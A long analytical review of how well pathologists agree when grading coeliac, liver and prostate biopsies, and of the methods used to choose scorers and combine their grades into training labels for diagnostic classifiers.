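Pournik, Alavian and colleagues (2014), in *Inter-observer and Intra-observer Agreement in Pathological Evaluation*, measured how well pathologists agreed with each other and with their own earlier readings of liver biopsies from Tehran. Two of four pathologists graded each of 100 biopsies, and after two months the first reader graded 91 of them again. For ballooning, the swelling of damaged liver cells, the intraclass correlation was 0.012 between two pathologists, which is almost no agreement, and 0.563 between a pathologist's own two readings. Each pathologist seems to have had a fairly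 stable idea of what a ballooned cell looks like, but one that differed from the others'. For fat in the liver, which is easier to recognise, the figures were much closer, at 0.654 between pathologists and 0.754 for the same pathologist.

Evidence from coeliac disease also suggests that scorers agree with themselves more than with each other. A 2019 study cited by Ghanghoria and colleagues tested a scale based on computer measurements. Agreement between scorers ranged from 24.6% to 71.5%, while scorers agreed with their own earlier readings 69.7% to 85.0% of the time. Taavela and colleagues found a smaller gap when readers measured the villi directly. The margin of error for the ratio was 0.32 when one reader measured twice and 0.45 between two readers.

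A scorer's agreement with their own earlier grades, or with other scorers, doesn't prove that a grade is correct. A scorer who habitually writes Marsh I where the rules call for Marsh II will do so again two months later. Scorers who trained in the same department may share a habit. In the Taavela experiment, all five pathologists misread the slanted section.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if a slide has one correct grade and two scorers grade it differently, at least one of them is wrong. Two scorers who disagree on 30% of slides therefore have an average error rate of at least 15%. The true rate may be much higher, because this calculation leaves out slides to which both gave the same wrong grade.

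### Panels grading the same coeliac slides

Peña cites average kappas of 0.35 for the modified Marsh score and 0.55 for the Corazza-Villanacci scale. These come from *Comparison of the interobserver reproducibility with different histologic criteria* (Corazza, Villanacci and colleagues, 2007), in which six pathologists graded 60 slides without clinical information. Ten slides came from people without coeliac disease, 13 from coeliac patients with normal villi but enlarged crypts and raised intraepithelial lymphocyte counts, and 37 from patients with villous atrophy. Each pathologist received the set twice and used both scales, in random order. The researchers averaged kappa over every pair of pathologists.

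The random order was a sensible precaution, but two of the researchers had devised the simpler scale. The slides were also not typical of hospital work, because more than a fifth showed the pattern of Marsh II, a grade that pathologists rarely see.

Villanacci, Lorenzi and colleagues (2018) later repeated the comparison with a different group in *Histopathological evaluation of duodenal biopsy in the PreventCD project*. They used 98 biopsies from a multinational study of children with a genetic risk of coeliac disease and an affected parent or sibling. The pathologists worked at centres with experience of the disease. They agreed closely on whether villous atrophy was present (kappa 0.84) but not on how severe it was (kappa 0.31 on the Marsh scale and 0.39 on the simpler one). Agreement was better when the patient had given more than four pieces of tissue. Only 57.1% of the biopsies were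 correctly oriented, yet orientation made no difference to kappa. Poor orientation may still cause errors, because pathologists can agree on the wrong grade for a badly cut section.

Ghanghoria and colleagues also cite two other comparisons. All four favour the simpler scale:

| Comparison | Biopsies | Kappa, modified Marsh | Kappa, Corazza-Villanacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pathologists, 2007 | 60 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
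| PreventCD, 2018 | 98 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Indian series, 2019 | 200 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Two pathologists, 2020 | 69 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The Indian figures come from an earlier paper by Ghanghoria's group. They are so much higher than the others that they probably reflect the choice of slides or the way the two readers worked.

In their 2026 paper on 356 biopsies, the researchers conclude that the simpler Corazza-Villanacci scale was more reproducible than the Marsh scale. However, they publish no kappa, only the number of biopsies that each of the two pathologists put in each grade, and these totals do not show how often the pathologists agreed on individual biopsies. On the Corazza-Villanacci scale the totals are nearly identical (41, 183 and 132 against 38, 182 and 136), but they would fit any number of matches from 9 to 352. On the Marsh scale the totals allow at most 326 matches, so the pathologists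 must have disagreed about the subtype of at least 30 biopsies.

### Panels making a diagnosis

In the largest of the coeliac panels, a 2024 study whose results Ghanghoria and colleagues quote, 13 pathologists sorted 100 scanned biopsies into normal, coeliac disease or indeterminate, without using Marsh grades. The set contained 40 normal slides, 40 coeliac slides and 20 indeterminate ones. With no information about the patients, pairs of pathologists chose the same category for 73% of slides on average, with a mean kappa of 0.59. By the reasoning above, if each slide had one correct category, the pathologists were wrong on average about at least 13.5% of the slides.

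The researchers then gave the same pathologists the same slides, renumbered, along with the patients' coeliac antibody and haemoglobin results. Agreement rose to 80% and kappa to 0.67. Doctors normally have such results, so these figures are closer to practice. It is less clear that the pathologists saw the tissue more accurately. A strongly positive antibody test pushes pathologists towards a diagnosis of coeliac disease, so two who were unsure about the villi can agree because of the blood test. A classifier that receives only the image does not have the blood results.

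*The Comparative Pathology Workbench* describes the online viewer used for an audit of this kind, apparently the same one. A smaller group of national experts discussed the few slides that had split the panel, aiming to reach a consensus on each or drop it from the audit. If they dropped any before the final count, that raised the published agreement somewhat.

Jaeckle and colleagues found higher agreement on an easier question. In their 2025 study, four specialists read ten normal slides, ten coeliac slides and ten with other diagnoses, so that the pathologists could be compared with a classifier. The researchers merged the normal slides with the other diagnoses, leaving only "coeliac" and "not coeliac". Pairs of specialists agreed on 90.3% of slides on average, with a kappa of 0.81. With only 30 slides, one changed answer moves the agreement between two specialists by more than three percentage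 points.

### Second readings of hospital reports

Panel studies show how pathologists grade when they know researchers are watching. But training labels often come from old hospital reports, and re-reading slides that a hospital has already graded is a more useful way to check these.

Pathologists at four Swedish university hospitals reported on biopsies from 402 children. Another reading was then done by one pathologist who did not know the first results and who graded the bulb and the rest of the duodenum separately on the Marsh scale. The two readings matched for 229 of 356 biopsies (64%), a kappa of 0.52. Disagreement was more common when there were fewer pieces of tissue, no sample from the bulb or no CD3 stain. In 23 of the 127 mismatched cases, the second pathologist found one site normal and the other at Marsh II or above, so the child's grade depended on which site the scorer used.

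The second pathologist also found damage typical of coeliac disease in 22 children whom the first reports had not placed in that range. Seven of them had coeliac antibodies, which suggests that the first reports had missed real cases. The blood test does not support the second reading for the other 15, and the second pathologist may have been wrong about them.

Viiri, Chongtham and Mäki (2026), in *Molecular histomorphometry and the emerging role of transcriptomics in celiac disease diagnosis*, call the reproducibility of Marsh grades unacceptable and give 0.486 as the best kappa. The Swedish result is slightly higher, even though the 0.486 came from a version of the scale that merged grades 0 and I. Their complaint still applies, since at either level of agreement a different pathologist would have graded a large share of the slides differently.

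Arguelles-Grande and colleagues looked at a wider range of workplaces. Their 102 biopsies came from patients who had been to another institution before visiting Columbia's coeliac centre in late 2009. The specialist disagreed with the original diagnosis in 26 cases (25%), and the number of patients with coeliac disease rose from 55 to 66. Agreement varied greatly between workplaces:

| Original reader | Biopsies | Kappa, diagnosis | Kappa, degree of atrophy |
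|---|---|---|---|
| University hospitals | 18 | 0.888 | 0.290 |
| Community hospitals | 46 | 0.465 | 0.211 |
| Commercial laboratories | 38 | 0.419 | 0.500 |

Commercial laboratories erred mostly by missing disease. They had called eight of the specialist's 21 coeliac biopsies normal and none of the specialist's normal biopsies coeliac. Community hospitals erred in both directions, calling three coeliac biopsies normal and four normal biopsies coeliac. The high university figure is based on only 18 biopsies, with one disagreement. Arguelles-Grande and colleagues also cite a study from Argentina in which community pathologists overdiagnosed coeliac disease, so the pattern of error probably depends on local habits.

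The study makes the original readers look worse than a fair test would, for two reasons. First, patients who seek out a specialist centre are more likely to have had a doubtful or unsatisfactory first diagnosis. Second, poor reporting lowers the kappas for atrophy, as misreading does. The researchers translated words such as "mild" and "severe" into Marsh subtypes, and treated vague or missing grades as separate categories that could hardly ever match the specialist's. The kappa was 0.292 over all 49 biopsies that both sides called coeliac, and 0.48 over the 32 for which both gave a clear subtype.

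Vague reports are also a problem for someone building a training set. Two-thirds of the outside reports gave no Marsh score, most did not mention intraepithelial lymphocytes, and none gave a villus-to-crypt ratio.

### Which features cause the trouble

A Marsh grade combines several judgements, and scorers agree on some more than others. In a study that Viiri and colleagues cite, five pathologists read biopsies from 66 patients with coeliac antibodies. Their agreement was moderate to good on villus height and crypt depth separately, fair to moderate on the ratio between them, and poor on whether IELs had increased. Because Marsh I depends on the IEL count alone, this poor agreement helps explain why the mild grades are so unreliable.

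In *Assessing Histologic Change in Serial Celiac Duodenal Biopsies Using Routine Pathology Practices*, Robert and colleagues tested more directly how specialists judge the architecture of the lining. Ten specialists from ten academic centres attended a live training session on recognising well-cut villi, then looked at 20 pairs of coeliac biopsies and chose the more damaged biopsy in each pair. The researchers checked these choices against earlier measurements of the villus-to-crypt ratio, so the experiment tested accuracy as well as agreement.

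At least eight of the ten chose correctly in 12 of the 20 pairs. They did worse when the ratios were closer together, although all ten were right about the pair with the smallest difference. When they were unsure about the villi, they chose the biopsy with more IELs, which misled them if the biopsy with the shorter villi had fewer. In 22 of the 40 biopsies, they had only one well-cut villus and crypt to judge by. The result is discouraging because they did not have to assign grades, and even the smallest difference in ratio, 0.46, was about as large as the margin of error between trained readers.

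### The same problem in the liver and the prostate

Liver pathologists have studied agreement on individual features for longer. The table shows four sets of results. The expert panel is the committee of the NASH Clinical Research Network, an American research group, whose kappas appear in Kleiner, Brunt and colleagues (2019), *Association of Histologic Disease Activity With Progression of Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease*. The comparison of a community pathologist with an expert comes from an earlier study that Kuwashiro and colleagues cite. The Tehran figures are from Pournik and colleagues, and the last column gives Kuwashiro and colleagues' own results.

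| Feature | Expert panel (kappa) | Community v. expert (kappa) | Tehran (intraclass correlation) | Local v. central, Japan (matching grades) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.654 | 62.7% |
| Inflammation | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.288 | 51.3% |
| Ballooning | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 48.7% |
| Scarring | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.504 | 43.3% |

The columns use different statistics, so only the order within each column is worth comparing. Agreement is highest for fat in all four columns and lowest for ballooning in the middle two. In the Japanese column, scarring has the lowest percentage, but exact matches are harder for scarring because it has five grades and ballooning has three. The expert panel agreed less about inflammation than about ballooning. Experience, or years of working together, seems to help a good deal with ballooning, where agreement was 0.54 among the panel and only 0.25 between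 the community pathologist and the expert.

In the Japanese study, a general pathologist at each of three hospitals graded the local patients' biopsies, and two liver specialists together graded the same 150 slides. The local pathologists diagnosed NASH, now called MASH, in 54% of patients and the specialists in 34%. The local pathologists also gave higher grades for every feature, and reported advanced scarring in 25.3% of patients, against 13.3% for the specialists. Kappa does not show which scorer grades higher, because its value is the same either way. A classifier trained on the local labels would probably learn to overdiagnose.

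The two sides agreed on whether the patient had NASH in 50.7% of cases. One side called 54% of patients positive and the other 34%, so chance alone would produce 49% agreement, which makes kappa about 0.04. Kuwashiro and colleagues report a kappa of 0.53 for the same comparison, which is hard to reconcile with these percentages. They warn that kappa can mislead and advise readers to look at the percentages too.

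In the 2026 study described earlier, pathologists judged whether 150 prostate biopsy slides contained cancer. The two specialists and the consensus of eleven other pathologists differed on only two slides. The eleven may have disagreed more among themselves than their consensus shows. Gleason grading requires a finer judgement, and pathologists commonly disagree about neighbouring grades.

### Presence against severity, coarse scales against fine ones

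Scorers agree more on whether coeliac disease is present than on how severe it is. The best evidence comes from studies in which the same people judged both for the same biopsies. In PreventCD, kappa was 0.84 for the presence of villous atrophy and 0.31 for its Marsh grade. In the university hospitals studied by Arguelles-Grande and colleagues, kappa was 0.888 for the diagnosis and 0.290 for the degree of atrophy. Only diseased biopsies have a severity to grade, so case mix differs somewhat between the two judgments, but this is unlikely to explain such wide gaps.

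In liver biopsies, scorers can agree less on whether a disease is present than on how severe its features are. Kleiner and colleagues' panel had a kappa of 0.66 for the diagnosis of steatohepatitis, compared with 0.77 for the amount of fat and 0.75 for scarring. The diagnosis depends on ballooning, which is harder to recognise than fat or scarring. Judgements of presence are stable when they depend on something obvious, such as missing villi.

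Scorers also agree more on coarse scales than on fine ones, and much of the difference arises because merging grades turns some disagreements into matches. The Columbia specialist and the outside pathologists both placed 32 biopsies in Marsh III. Merging IIIa with IIIb, as the Corazza-Villanacci scale does, raises the matches among these from 21 to 26 and kappa from 0.48 to 0.63, from the same readings. Of the four gains in the comparisons of the two scales, two are smaller than this gain of 0.15 and two are larger. The simpler scale's fixed cut-offs may also help, but none of those comparisons separates their effect from the effect of merging grades. A coarse label is still safer to train on if treatment does not depend on the lost detail, and for the subtypes of Marsh III it mostly does not.

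Agreement was lower at the mild end of the scale. The outside pathologists called all five of the specialist's Marsh I biopsies and the only Marsh II biopsy normal, along with six of the 22 graded IIIa. They never called IIIb or IIIc normal. Six mild biopsies are far too few for a reliable estimate, and few of the other studies publish agreement for each grade separately. The line between Marsh I and Marsh II is therefore one of the least tested on the scale, though it can affect whether a patient with positive antibodies is put on a lifelong diet.

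## Choosing the scorers and combining their scores into one label

Researchers who build a training set from pathologists' grades have to decide whose grades to use and what to do when they conflict. The cheapest labels are the diagnoses already in hospital files. They can also ask one expert to regrade the slides, train students to mark them under supervision, or recruit a panel.

### Labels from hospital reports

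Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images* that reading a pathology report takes 30 seconds to a minute, while examining the slide takes about half an hour. They tested whether software could do the reading as well, using reports from an Italian and a Dutch hospital. Their program, SKET, combines hand-written rules with machine learning to extract diagnoses from free text.

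Marini and colleagues had 1,499 training slides for coeliac disease. The program labelled 264 of them coeliac, while people labelled 284, so the program missed at least 20 diseased slides, just over 1% of all the slides but 7% of the diseased ones. At the Italian hospital it missed at least 14 of 61 diseased slides (23%). The error rate can therefore be low overall but high in the rarer class. Classifiers trained on the program's labels still did about as well as those trained on the manual ones, and Marini and colleagues put the tolerable share of wrong labels at about 10%.

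The manual labels seem to come from the same reports, so the comparison tests how well the program read the reports, not whether the pathologists were right. Matching text to slides could also introduce errors. Each Dutch report describes a block of tissue, which may yield several slides, and the researchers had to split the text and assign each part to a slide.

Many pathology reports leave out the grade, so they are a better source of diagnoses than of grades. The Cambridge team behind Jaeckle and colleagues' classifier told The Pathologist, a trade magazine, that they trained it on whether celiac disease was present because pathologists do not always apply the Marsh scale consistently in routine work. Earlier researchers had mostly made the same choice. *Survey on computer aided decision support for diagnosis of celiac disease* (2015) found only four publications that tried to separate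 Marsh 0, IIIa, IIIb and IIIc, with classification rates between 50% and 68%.

### One expert, or students and a final check

A single expert who grades every slide will be fairly consistent, and a classifier can learn one person's grading habits more easily than a mixture of several people's. But the classifier will also learn that expert's mistakes. PathAI, a Boston company that develops software for reading biopsies, trained an early liver-scoring system on one pathologist's scores, then switched to a panel for its successor.

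Expert time is expensive, so some teams give most of the labelling to trained non-pathologists. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) describe how their group relabelled 546 slides from PANDA, a public competition in grading prostate biopsies by computer. The group recruited premedical students at Brigham Young University and taught them prostate histology, the Gleason system, the shapes of glands and the annotation software. Supervised by senior reviewers, the students marked each gland as benign or as Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5. A pathologist with more than 30 years' experience made the final check. The project took about three years, an average of roughly 15 slides a month.

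Checking students' annotations saves the pathologist from outlining thousands of glands, but it is not the same as grading independently. The pathologist has to notice a mistake before correcting it, and will probably leave a borderline gland as the student marked it. Ebbert and Della Corte do not report how often the pathologist overruled the students, which would be the most useful figure for judging that risk. The labels also depend on one person's idea of where pattern 3 ends and pattern 4 begins, a boundary that can decide whether a patient is treated or only monitored.

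Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by asking pathologists for simpler judgements. In *A feasibility study using quantitative and interpretable histological analyses of celiac disease* (2024), specialist pathologists labelled 8,356 regions of duodenal tissue as structures such as villous surface, crypt or blood vessel. Researchers trained a program on these regions and used it, with an existing program that identifies cells, to measure stand-ins for the components of the Marsh score. Pathologists probably disagree less about whether something is a crypt than about whether a biopsy is Marsh IIIa or IIIb. Someone still has to choose the cut-offs that turn the measurements into a grade.

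### A panel with an entrance examination

PathAI's current liver system, AIM-MASH, scores biopsies in drug trials for MASH. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (Iyer, Juyal and colleagues, 2024) describes how pathologists contributed to the system. Some outlined features such as fat, ballooned cells and scar tissue, some graded whole slides for fat, inflammation, ballooning and scarring, and some did both.

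Candidates had to pass a 20-case examination before grading whole slides. PathAI compared each candidate's grades with the median of three pathologists from the NASH Clinical Research Network, and one of PathAI's liver specialists used the agreement figures to select scorers. Twenty cases can exclude a very poor scorer but cannot rank the others reliably. If the pass mark were 16 matches out of 20 on a given feature, a candidate who matches the experts on 70% of biopsies in the long run would pass 24% of the time, and one who matches them on 80% would fail 37% of the time.

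The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), which uses the system's older name, AIM-NASH, describes how the drawn annotations were checked. PathAI pathologists reviewed a random sample of about 10% of the annotations during each contributor's first rounds. If someone had misidentified a feature many times, the company removed all of that person's annotations of that feature and kept the rest, so a pathologist who often misidentified ballooning could still contribute annotations of fat. Iyer and colleagues describe a stricter process, in which PathAI pathologists reviewed all the annotations and excluded those they judged poor. After each round of training, the company's pathologists also reviewed the program's errors and asked for more annotations of the features involved.

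The two documents give different figures for the size of the panel:

| | Iyer and colleagues | European Medicines Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists who drew annotations | 59 | 76 |
| Annotations | 103,579 | 116,346 |
| Pathologists who graded whole slides | 5 in one passage, 8 in another | 10 |
| H&E training slides | 8,747 | 8,739 |

Neither document explains the differences. The numbers of slides are almost identical, so a larger slide collection is not the reason. The lower count may leave out people whose work the company removed, or the higher one may include annotations it collected later. For the part of the system that assigns grades, the important figure is the number of people who graded whole slides, which could be five, eight or ten.

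Selecting scorers this way makes their grades more alike, but whether it makes them more accurate depends on the people who set the standard. If PathAI's reviewers had an unusual idea of ballooning, their checks would have removed pathologists who graded it correctly.

### Better scorers or more labels

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Variability Matters*, tested whether removing weak scorers improves a classifier. They had 120 pathologists mark cells, chiefly tumour cells and lymphocytes, on patches from 12,326 slides of 16 types of cancer. They hid 150 control patches among these and compared each pathologist's marks on the controls with those of an "anchor", the pathologist who had annotated the most control patches. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of the anchor's cells that the pathologist found with the share of the pathologist's marks that matched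 the anchor's. A perfect match scores 1. The median score was 0.70, and scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.83.

The researchers sorted the training patches by the score of the pathologist who had marked them. They trained the same classifier on different portions and measured its F1 score, here out of 100, on separate patches:

| Training patches | Classifier's F1 | Annotation time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
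| Lowest-scoring quarter | 58.92 | 598 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 60.77 | 575 |
| Lowest-scoring half | 60.87 | 1,122 |
| Highest-scoring half | 62.03 | 1,176 |
| All except the lowest quarter | 62.18 | 1,703 |
| All | 61.76 | 2,298 |

Leaving out the lowest-scoring quarter of the labels improved the classifier by a small but statistically significant amount. The highest-scoring half did about as well as the whole set and took half as much of the pathologists' time. Quantity still mattered, because the lowest-scoring half did as well as the highest-scoring quarter, though it took twice as much of their time.

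The gains are small, and they depend on an anchor whom the researchers chose for the amount of work done, not for accuracy. A pathologist who was better than the anchor would have had a low score. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the anchor performed well. Marking cells is also a different task from grading, so the saving might be larger or smaller for Marsh grades. Hidden controls would still be easy to copy. A team collecting Marsh grades could mix in a few dozen well-cut biopsies with known villus-to-crypt ratios to get a standard that does not depend on any one scorer's opinion.

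A smaller prostate dataset, Gleason 2019, suggests a similar conclusion. Six pathologists with one to 27 years' experience outlined the Gleason patterns on up to 246 images of small tissue samples. In *Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2021) cut the images into patches and trained a separate classifier on each pathologist's labels. Pathologist 1 supplied 6,506 patches and pathologist 6 supplied 2,060, but the two classifiers performed about equally well. Pathologist 6 agreed more closely with the group's majority vote (kappa 0.79, compared with 0.52 for pathologist 1). Ju and colleagues conclude that label quality matters more than quantity.

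A comparison of two people is weak evidence, and the vote used as the standard included each pathologist's own opinion. Still, the dataset shows how much grading habits can differ. Pathologists 1 and 4 both labelled 244 images. Pathologist 1 called 3% of the resulting patches benign and 9% Gleason pattern 5, while pathologist 4 called 21% benign and 1% pattern 5. Classifiers trained on these two sets of labels would learn to grade prostate cancer very differently.

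### Turning several grades into one

The simplest way to combine grades is to take the one with the most votes. For ordered scales, researchers can also line the grades up by severity and take the middle one, the median. With three scorers, the two rules give the same result whenever at least two scorers agree. They can differ in other cases, as these invented examples show:

| Marsh grades from the scorers | Most votes | Median |
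|---|---|---|
| IIIa, IIIa, IIIb | IIIa | IIIa |
| I, II, IIIa | No winner | II |
| I, I, IIIa, IIIb, IIIc | I | IIIa |

In the last row, three of the five scorers saw villous atrophy, but they split their votes among its subtypes, so Marsh I got the most votes. The two rules therefore put the biopsy on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. Voting first on whether there is atrophy, then on its degree, avoids this problem.

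True Marsh II is rare, but the median of the scorers' grades can easily be II when one scorer sees normal villi and another sees atrophy. Many biopsies may therefore be labelled II only because the scorers disagreed, and a classifier trained on these labels would learn a grade that has little to do with enlarged crypts.

Some teams use a third scorer only when the first two disagree. For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same answer as a majority of three independent scorers and takes less work. The two readings in the Swedish children's study matched for 64% of biopsies, so 36% would have needed a tie-breaker, and the average would have been 2.36 readings per biopsy instead of three. The European Medicines Agency calls this the usual method in clinical trials, and PathAI used it to make the reference labels in most of its validation studies. If the third scorer sees the earlier grades,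 that opinion is no longer independent. On a scale with several grades, a team also has to decide whether the tie-breaker may choose a grade that neither of the others gave.

Scorers can also discuss a slide until they agree. Discussion can correct errors that voting cannot. For example, one scorer may point out that the section was cut at a slant and persuade the others. But discussion can also let the most senior or confident person decide. The main obstacle is time. Hong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *RaLMPH*, consider discussion impractical for the number of slides that training requires. They used agreed diagnoses for their 684 test slides and separate opinions for their training slides.

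All these methods record a single label per slide, so the training data do not distinguish a slide on which all six scorers agreed from one on which they split four to two.

### When a majority is right

Suppose three scorers each decide correctly 80% of the time whether a biopsy shows atrophy, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of biopsies, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such scorers, the majority would be right on 94.2%.

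Majority voting works only if each scorer is right more often than wrong. On a group of difficult biopsies that each scorer reads correctly 40% of the time, the majority of three is right on only 35.2%. Biopsies showing mild coeliac disease may be such a group, judging by the Marsh I biopsies that outside pathologists called normal in the Columbia study. A panel of similar pathologists would probably outvote any member who recognised the disease.

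Voting also wastes the skill of a good scorer. Suppose scorer A is right 90% of the time and scorers B and C are right 60% of the time. Their majority is right in these cases:

- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4%
- A and one of the others are right: 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%
- B and C are right and A is wrong: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%

The total is 79.2%, so the researchers would do better to ignore B and C and use A's grades alone.

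A weighted vote solves this by giving each scorer a weight of ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that scorer gets right. A has a weight of 2.20, and B and C have 0.41 each. When A sees atrophy and the other two do not, A outvotes them by 2.20 to 0.81. If half of all biopsies show atrophy, A is right in 80% of these disputes. It would take six scorers like B and C, all in agreement, to outvote A.

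This arithmetic fails when scorers make the same mistakes. Suppose again that three scorers are each right 80% of the time, but that all three misjudge 10% of the slides because they are badly cut. On the other slides each is right 88.9% of the time, which keeps the overall figure at 80%. The majority is right on 86.9% of all slides, and adding more scorers cannot raise this above 90%. If the errors coincide completely, three scorers are no better than one. A vote on the slanted section in the Taavela experiment would have produced a unanimous wrong label.

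### Estimating how reliable each scorer is

A weighted vote requires each scorer's accuracy, which researchers usually do not know. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates it from the grades alone. It works because good scorers agree with one another more than poor ones do. In the example above, if half the biopsies show atrophy, A agrees with B on 58% of them and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on only 52%, barely more than chance. If their errors are unrelated, the only accuracies above 50% that produce these figures are 90% for A and 60% each for B and C.

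With several grades, the calculation proceeds in rounds:

1. Give every slide a provisional label, usually the majority vote.
2. For each scorer, make a table of how often he or she recorded each grade on slides with each provisional label. For slides labelled IIIa, for example, it shows the share that the scorer called 0, I, II, IIIa and so on. Also count how common each provisional label is.
3. For every slide, calculate the probability of each possible grade. Multiply the frequency of that grade by the chance, taken from the tables, that each scorer would have recorded what he or she did. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
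4. Use these probabilities as the new provisional labels and return to step 2, until the figures stop changing.

In the example, the first round compares the scorers with the majority vote and estimates their accuracy at 82% for A and 76% each for B and C. The estimates for B and C are too high because their own scores helped decide the vote. Over later rounds, the estimates gradually settle at 90% for A and 60% each for B and C. When A alone sees atrophy, the method now gives atrophy a probability of 80%.

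Each scorer's table is a transition matrix, which lists the probability that the scorer records each grade for each true grade. On the modified Marsh scale without type IV, each matrix has 30 unknown values. A dataset with almost no Marsh II cases has too few to estimate reliably how often a scorer mistakes II for I, though this is one of the most important errors for treatment.

The method fails when scorers share habits. Suppose B and C trained together and always give the same answer, which is still right only 60% of the time. A agrees with each of them on 58% of slides. The calculation therefore gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 58%. A few slides with independently established labels, such as properly recut biopsies, would expose the mistake.

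STAPLE, which Simon Warfield and colleagues published in 2004, applies the same idea to outlines. It treats each pixel as a separate decision, inside or outside the region. It estimates each scorer's sensitivity and specificity, uses them to calculate the probability that each pixel belongs to the region, then re-estimates the scorers and repeats. Most of an image usually lies outside the region, so every scorer appears to have a very high specificity, and a single mark becomes strong evidence. If a scorer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, marking a pixel multiplies the odds that it belongs to the region by 80, while leaving it blank multiplies them by about 0.2, so one scorer's mark can outweigh two blanks. Cropping the image closely around the disputed region reduces this effect.

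### Keeping every score

Researchers can also train on all the opinions without choosing between them. If three of four scorers call a biopsy coeliac, its soft label is 0.75 for coeliac and 0.25 for not coeliac. The penalty formula described earlier becomes

Penalty = −0.75 × ln(p) − 0.25 × ln(1 − p)

where p is the classifier's probability of coeliac disease. An output of 0.75 gives the lowest possible penalty, 0.56, and an output of 0.99 gives 1.16. With a majority label of "coeliac", the output of 0.99 would have cost only 0.01. Soft labels thus discourage a classifier from being certain about slides that divided the scorers.

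Drawing one scorer's label at random each time an image comes up in training gives a similar result. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) finds the two approaches closely matched on measures of how good the predicted probabilities are. Majority voting did substantially worse, as did label smoothing, which moves a fixed small share of every label to the other classes regardless of what the scorers thought. Results worsened steadily the longer the same random draw was kept, so the label needs to be redrawn each time.

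*Same Target, Different Basins* included experiments with 5 to 50 labels per image. Two or three are common in pathology, and a soft label made from so few is a crude estimate of how divided a larger panel would be. It also doesn't show whether a two-to-one split came from a difficult slide or a careless scorer.

AIM-MASH accounts for differences between scorers by estimating how severely each one grades. PathAI treated each pathologist's grade for a slide as a separate training example. The program estimates disease severity on a continuous scale, where values from 1 to 2 correspond to grade 1 and 2 to 3 to grade 2. During training, it adds a correction for the pathologist who gave the grade. Suppose it estimates a slide at 1.8 for fat, and pathologist A usually grades 0.4 higher than the rest. It predicts 2.2 for A, which is grade 2, and incurs little penalty if A did record grade 2. Training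 adjusts A's correction using only the slides A graded. When the finished program scores a new biopsy, it drops all the corrections and reports 1.8, which is grade 1.

This correction suits scorers who are consistently strict or lenient, like the local pathologists in the Japanese liver study, but does little to correct random mistakes. Iyer and colleagues call the result an "unbiased estimate", but the correction removes only differences between the pathologists. If all of them grade 0.3 too high, the error cannot be detected from their scores and remains in the estimate. PathAI's tests compared the whole system with expert panels, so they do not show how much the corrections contributed.

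On the Gleason 2019 data, the more elaborate ways of combining opinions had little advantage over majority voting. Ju and colleagues trained one classifier per pathologist, had each predict labels for the images its pathologist had not marked, and averaged the six outputs. At their best points in training, the average reached an F1 score of 82.4 and a single classifier trained on the majority vote reached 81.9. By the end of training, the average scored 78.5 and the majority-vote classifier 80.0. The researchers' own method, which gives less weight to doubtful labels, peaked at 83.2 but finished at 79.4, also below the majority-vote classifier.

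Xiao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Pathological Image Segmentation with Noisy Labels*, used the same images to train a second network that sets how much weight each pathologist's label gets at each pixel. The learned weights raised the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and reference regions on a scale of 0 to 100, from 59.0 to 59.4 with one classifier and from 58.5 to 60.3 with another. The researchers suggest that such weights are hard to learn. They had only 195 images for training and validation, with labels from three pathologists.

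Hong and colleagues similarly assume in RaLMPH, a 2026 method for whole slides, that a pathologist may be more reliable on some kinds of tissue than on others. For each of 698 training slides, six pathologists each divided 100% of their confidence among seven types of colon polyp. For each slide, the method finds up to ten others that look similar, counting slides as further apart if their appearance is variable and the pathologists disagreed about them. It ranks the pathologists by how closely their labels on these neighbours match the panel's average. If the panel largely agreed on the original slide, its label stays almost unchanged. If the panel was divided on it but agreed on the neighbours, up to half of the new label comes from the neighbours, with more weight for the higher-ranked pathologists.

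Hong and colleagues tested the method with two existing classifier designs, TransMIL and DTFD-MIL-AFS. They compared it with simpler methods and with GLAD, a relative of the Dawid-Skene method:

| Method | TransMIL: accuracy | TransMIL: area under curve | DTFD-MIL-AFS: accuracy | DTFD-MIL-AFS: area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 61.6% | 92.0% | 66.5% | 90.4% |
| Soft labels | 61.9% | 93.3% | 69.7% | 91.3% |
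| One classifier per pathologist, averaged | 61.7% | 93.5% | 68.0% | 92.3% |
| GLAD | 61.3% | 88.7% | 70.8% | 89.0% |
| RaLMPH | 62.7% | 94.1% | 71.8% | 91.3% |

RaLMPH had the highest accuracy with both designs, but it led the next best method by about one percentage point, or six or seven of the 684 test slides, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. With DTFD-MIL-AFS, averaging one classifier per pathologist gave a higher area under the curve than RaLMPH.

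RaLMPH had some statistically significant gains on two public breast cancer datasets, using scores from six simulated pathologists. The researchers made each simulated pathologist more reliable on some groups of similar slides than on others, which is the pattern RaLMPH is designed to find, so these tests favour it. The method also rates pathologists by how closely they agree with the panel's average, so a mistake shared by most of the panel would raise the ratings of those who made it.

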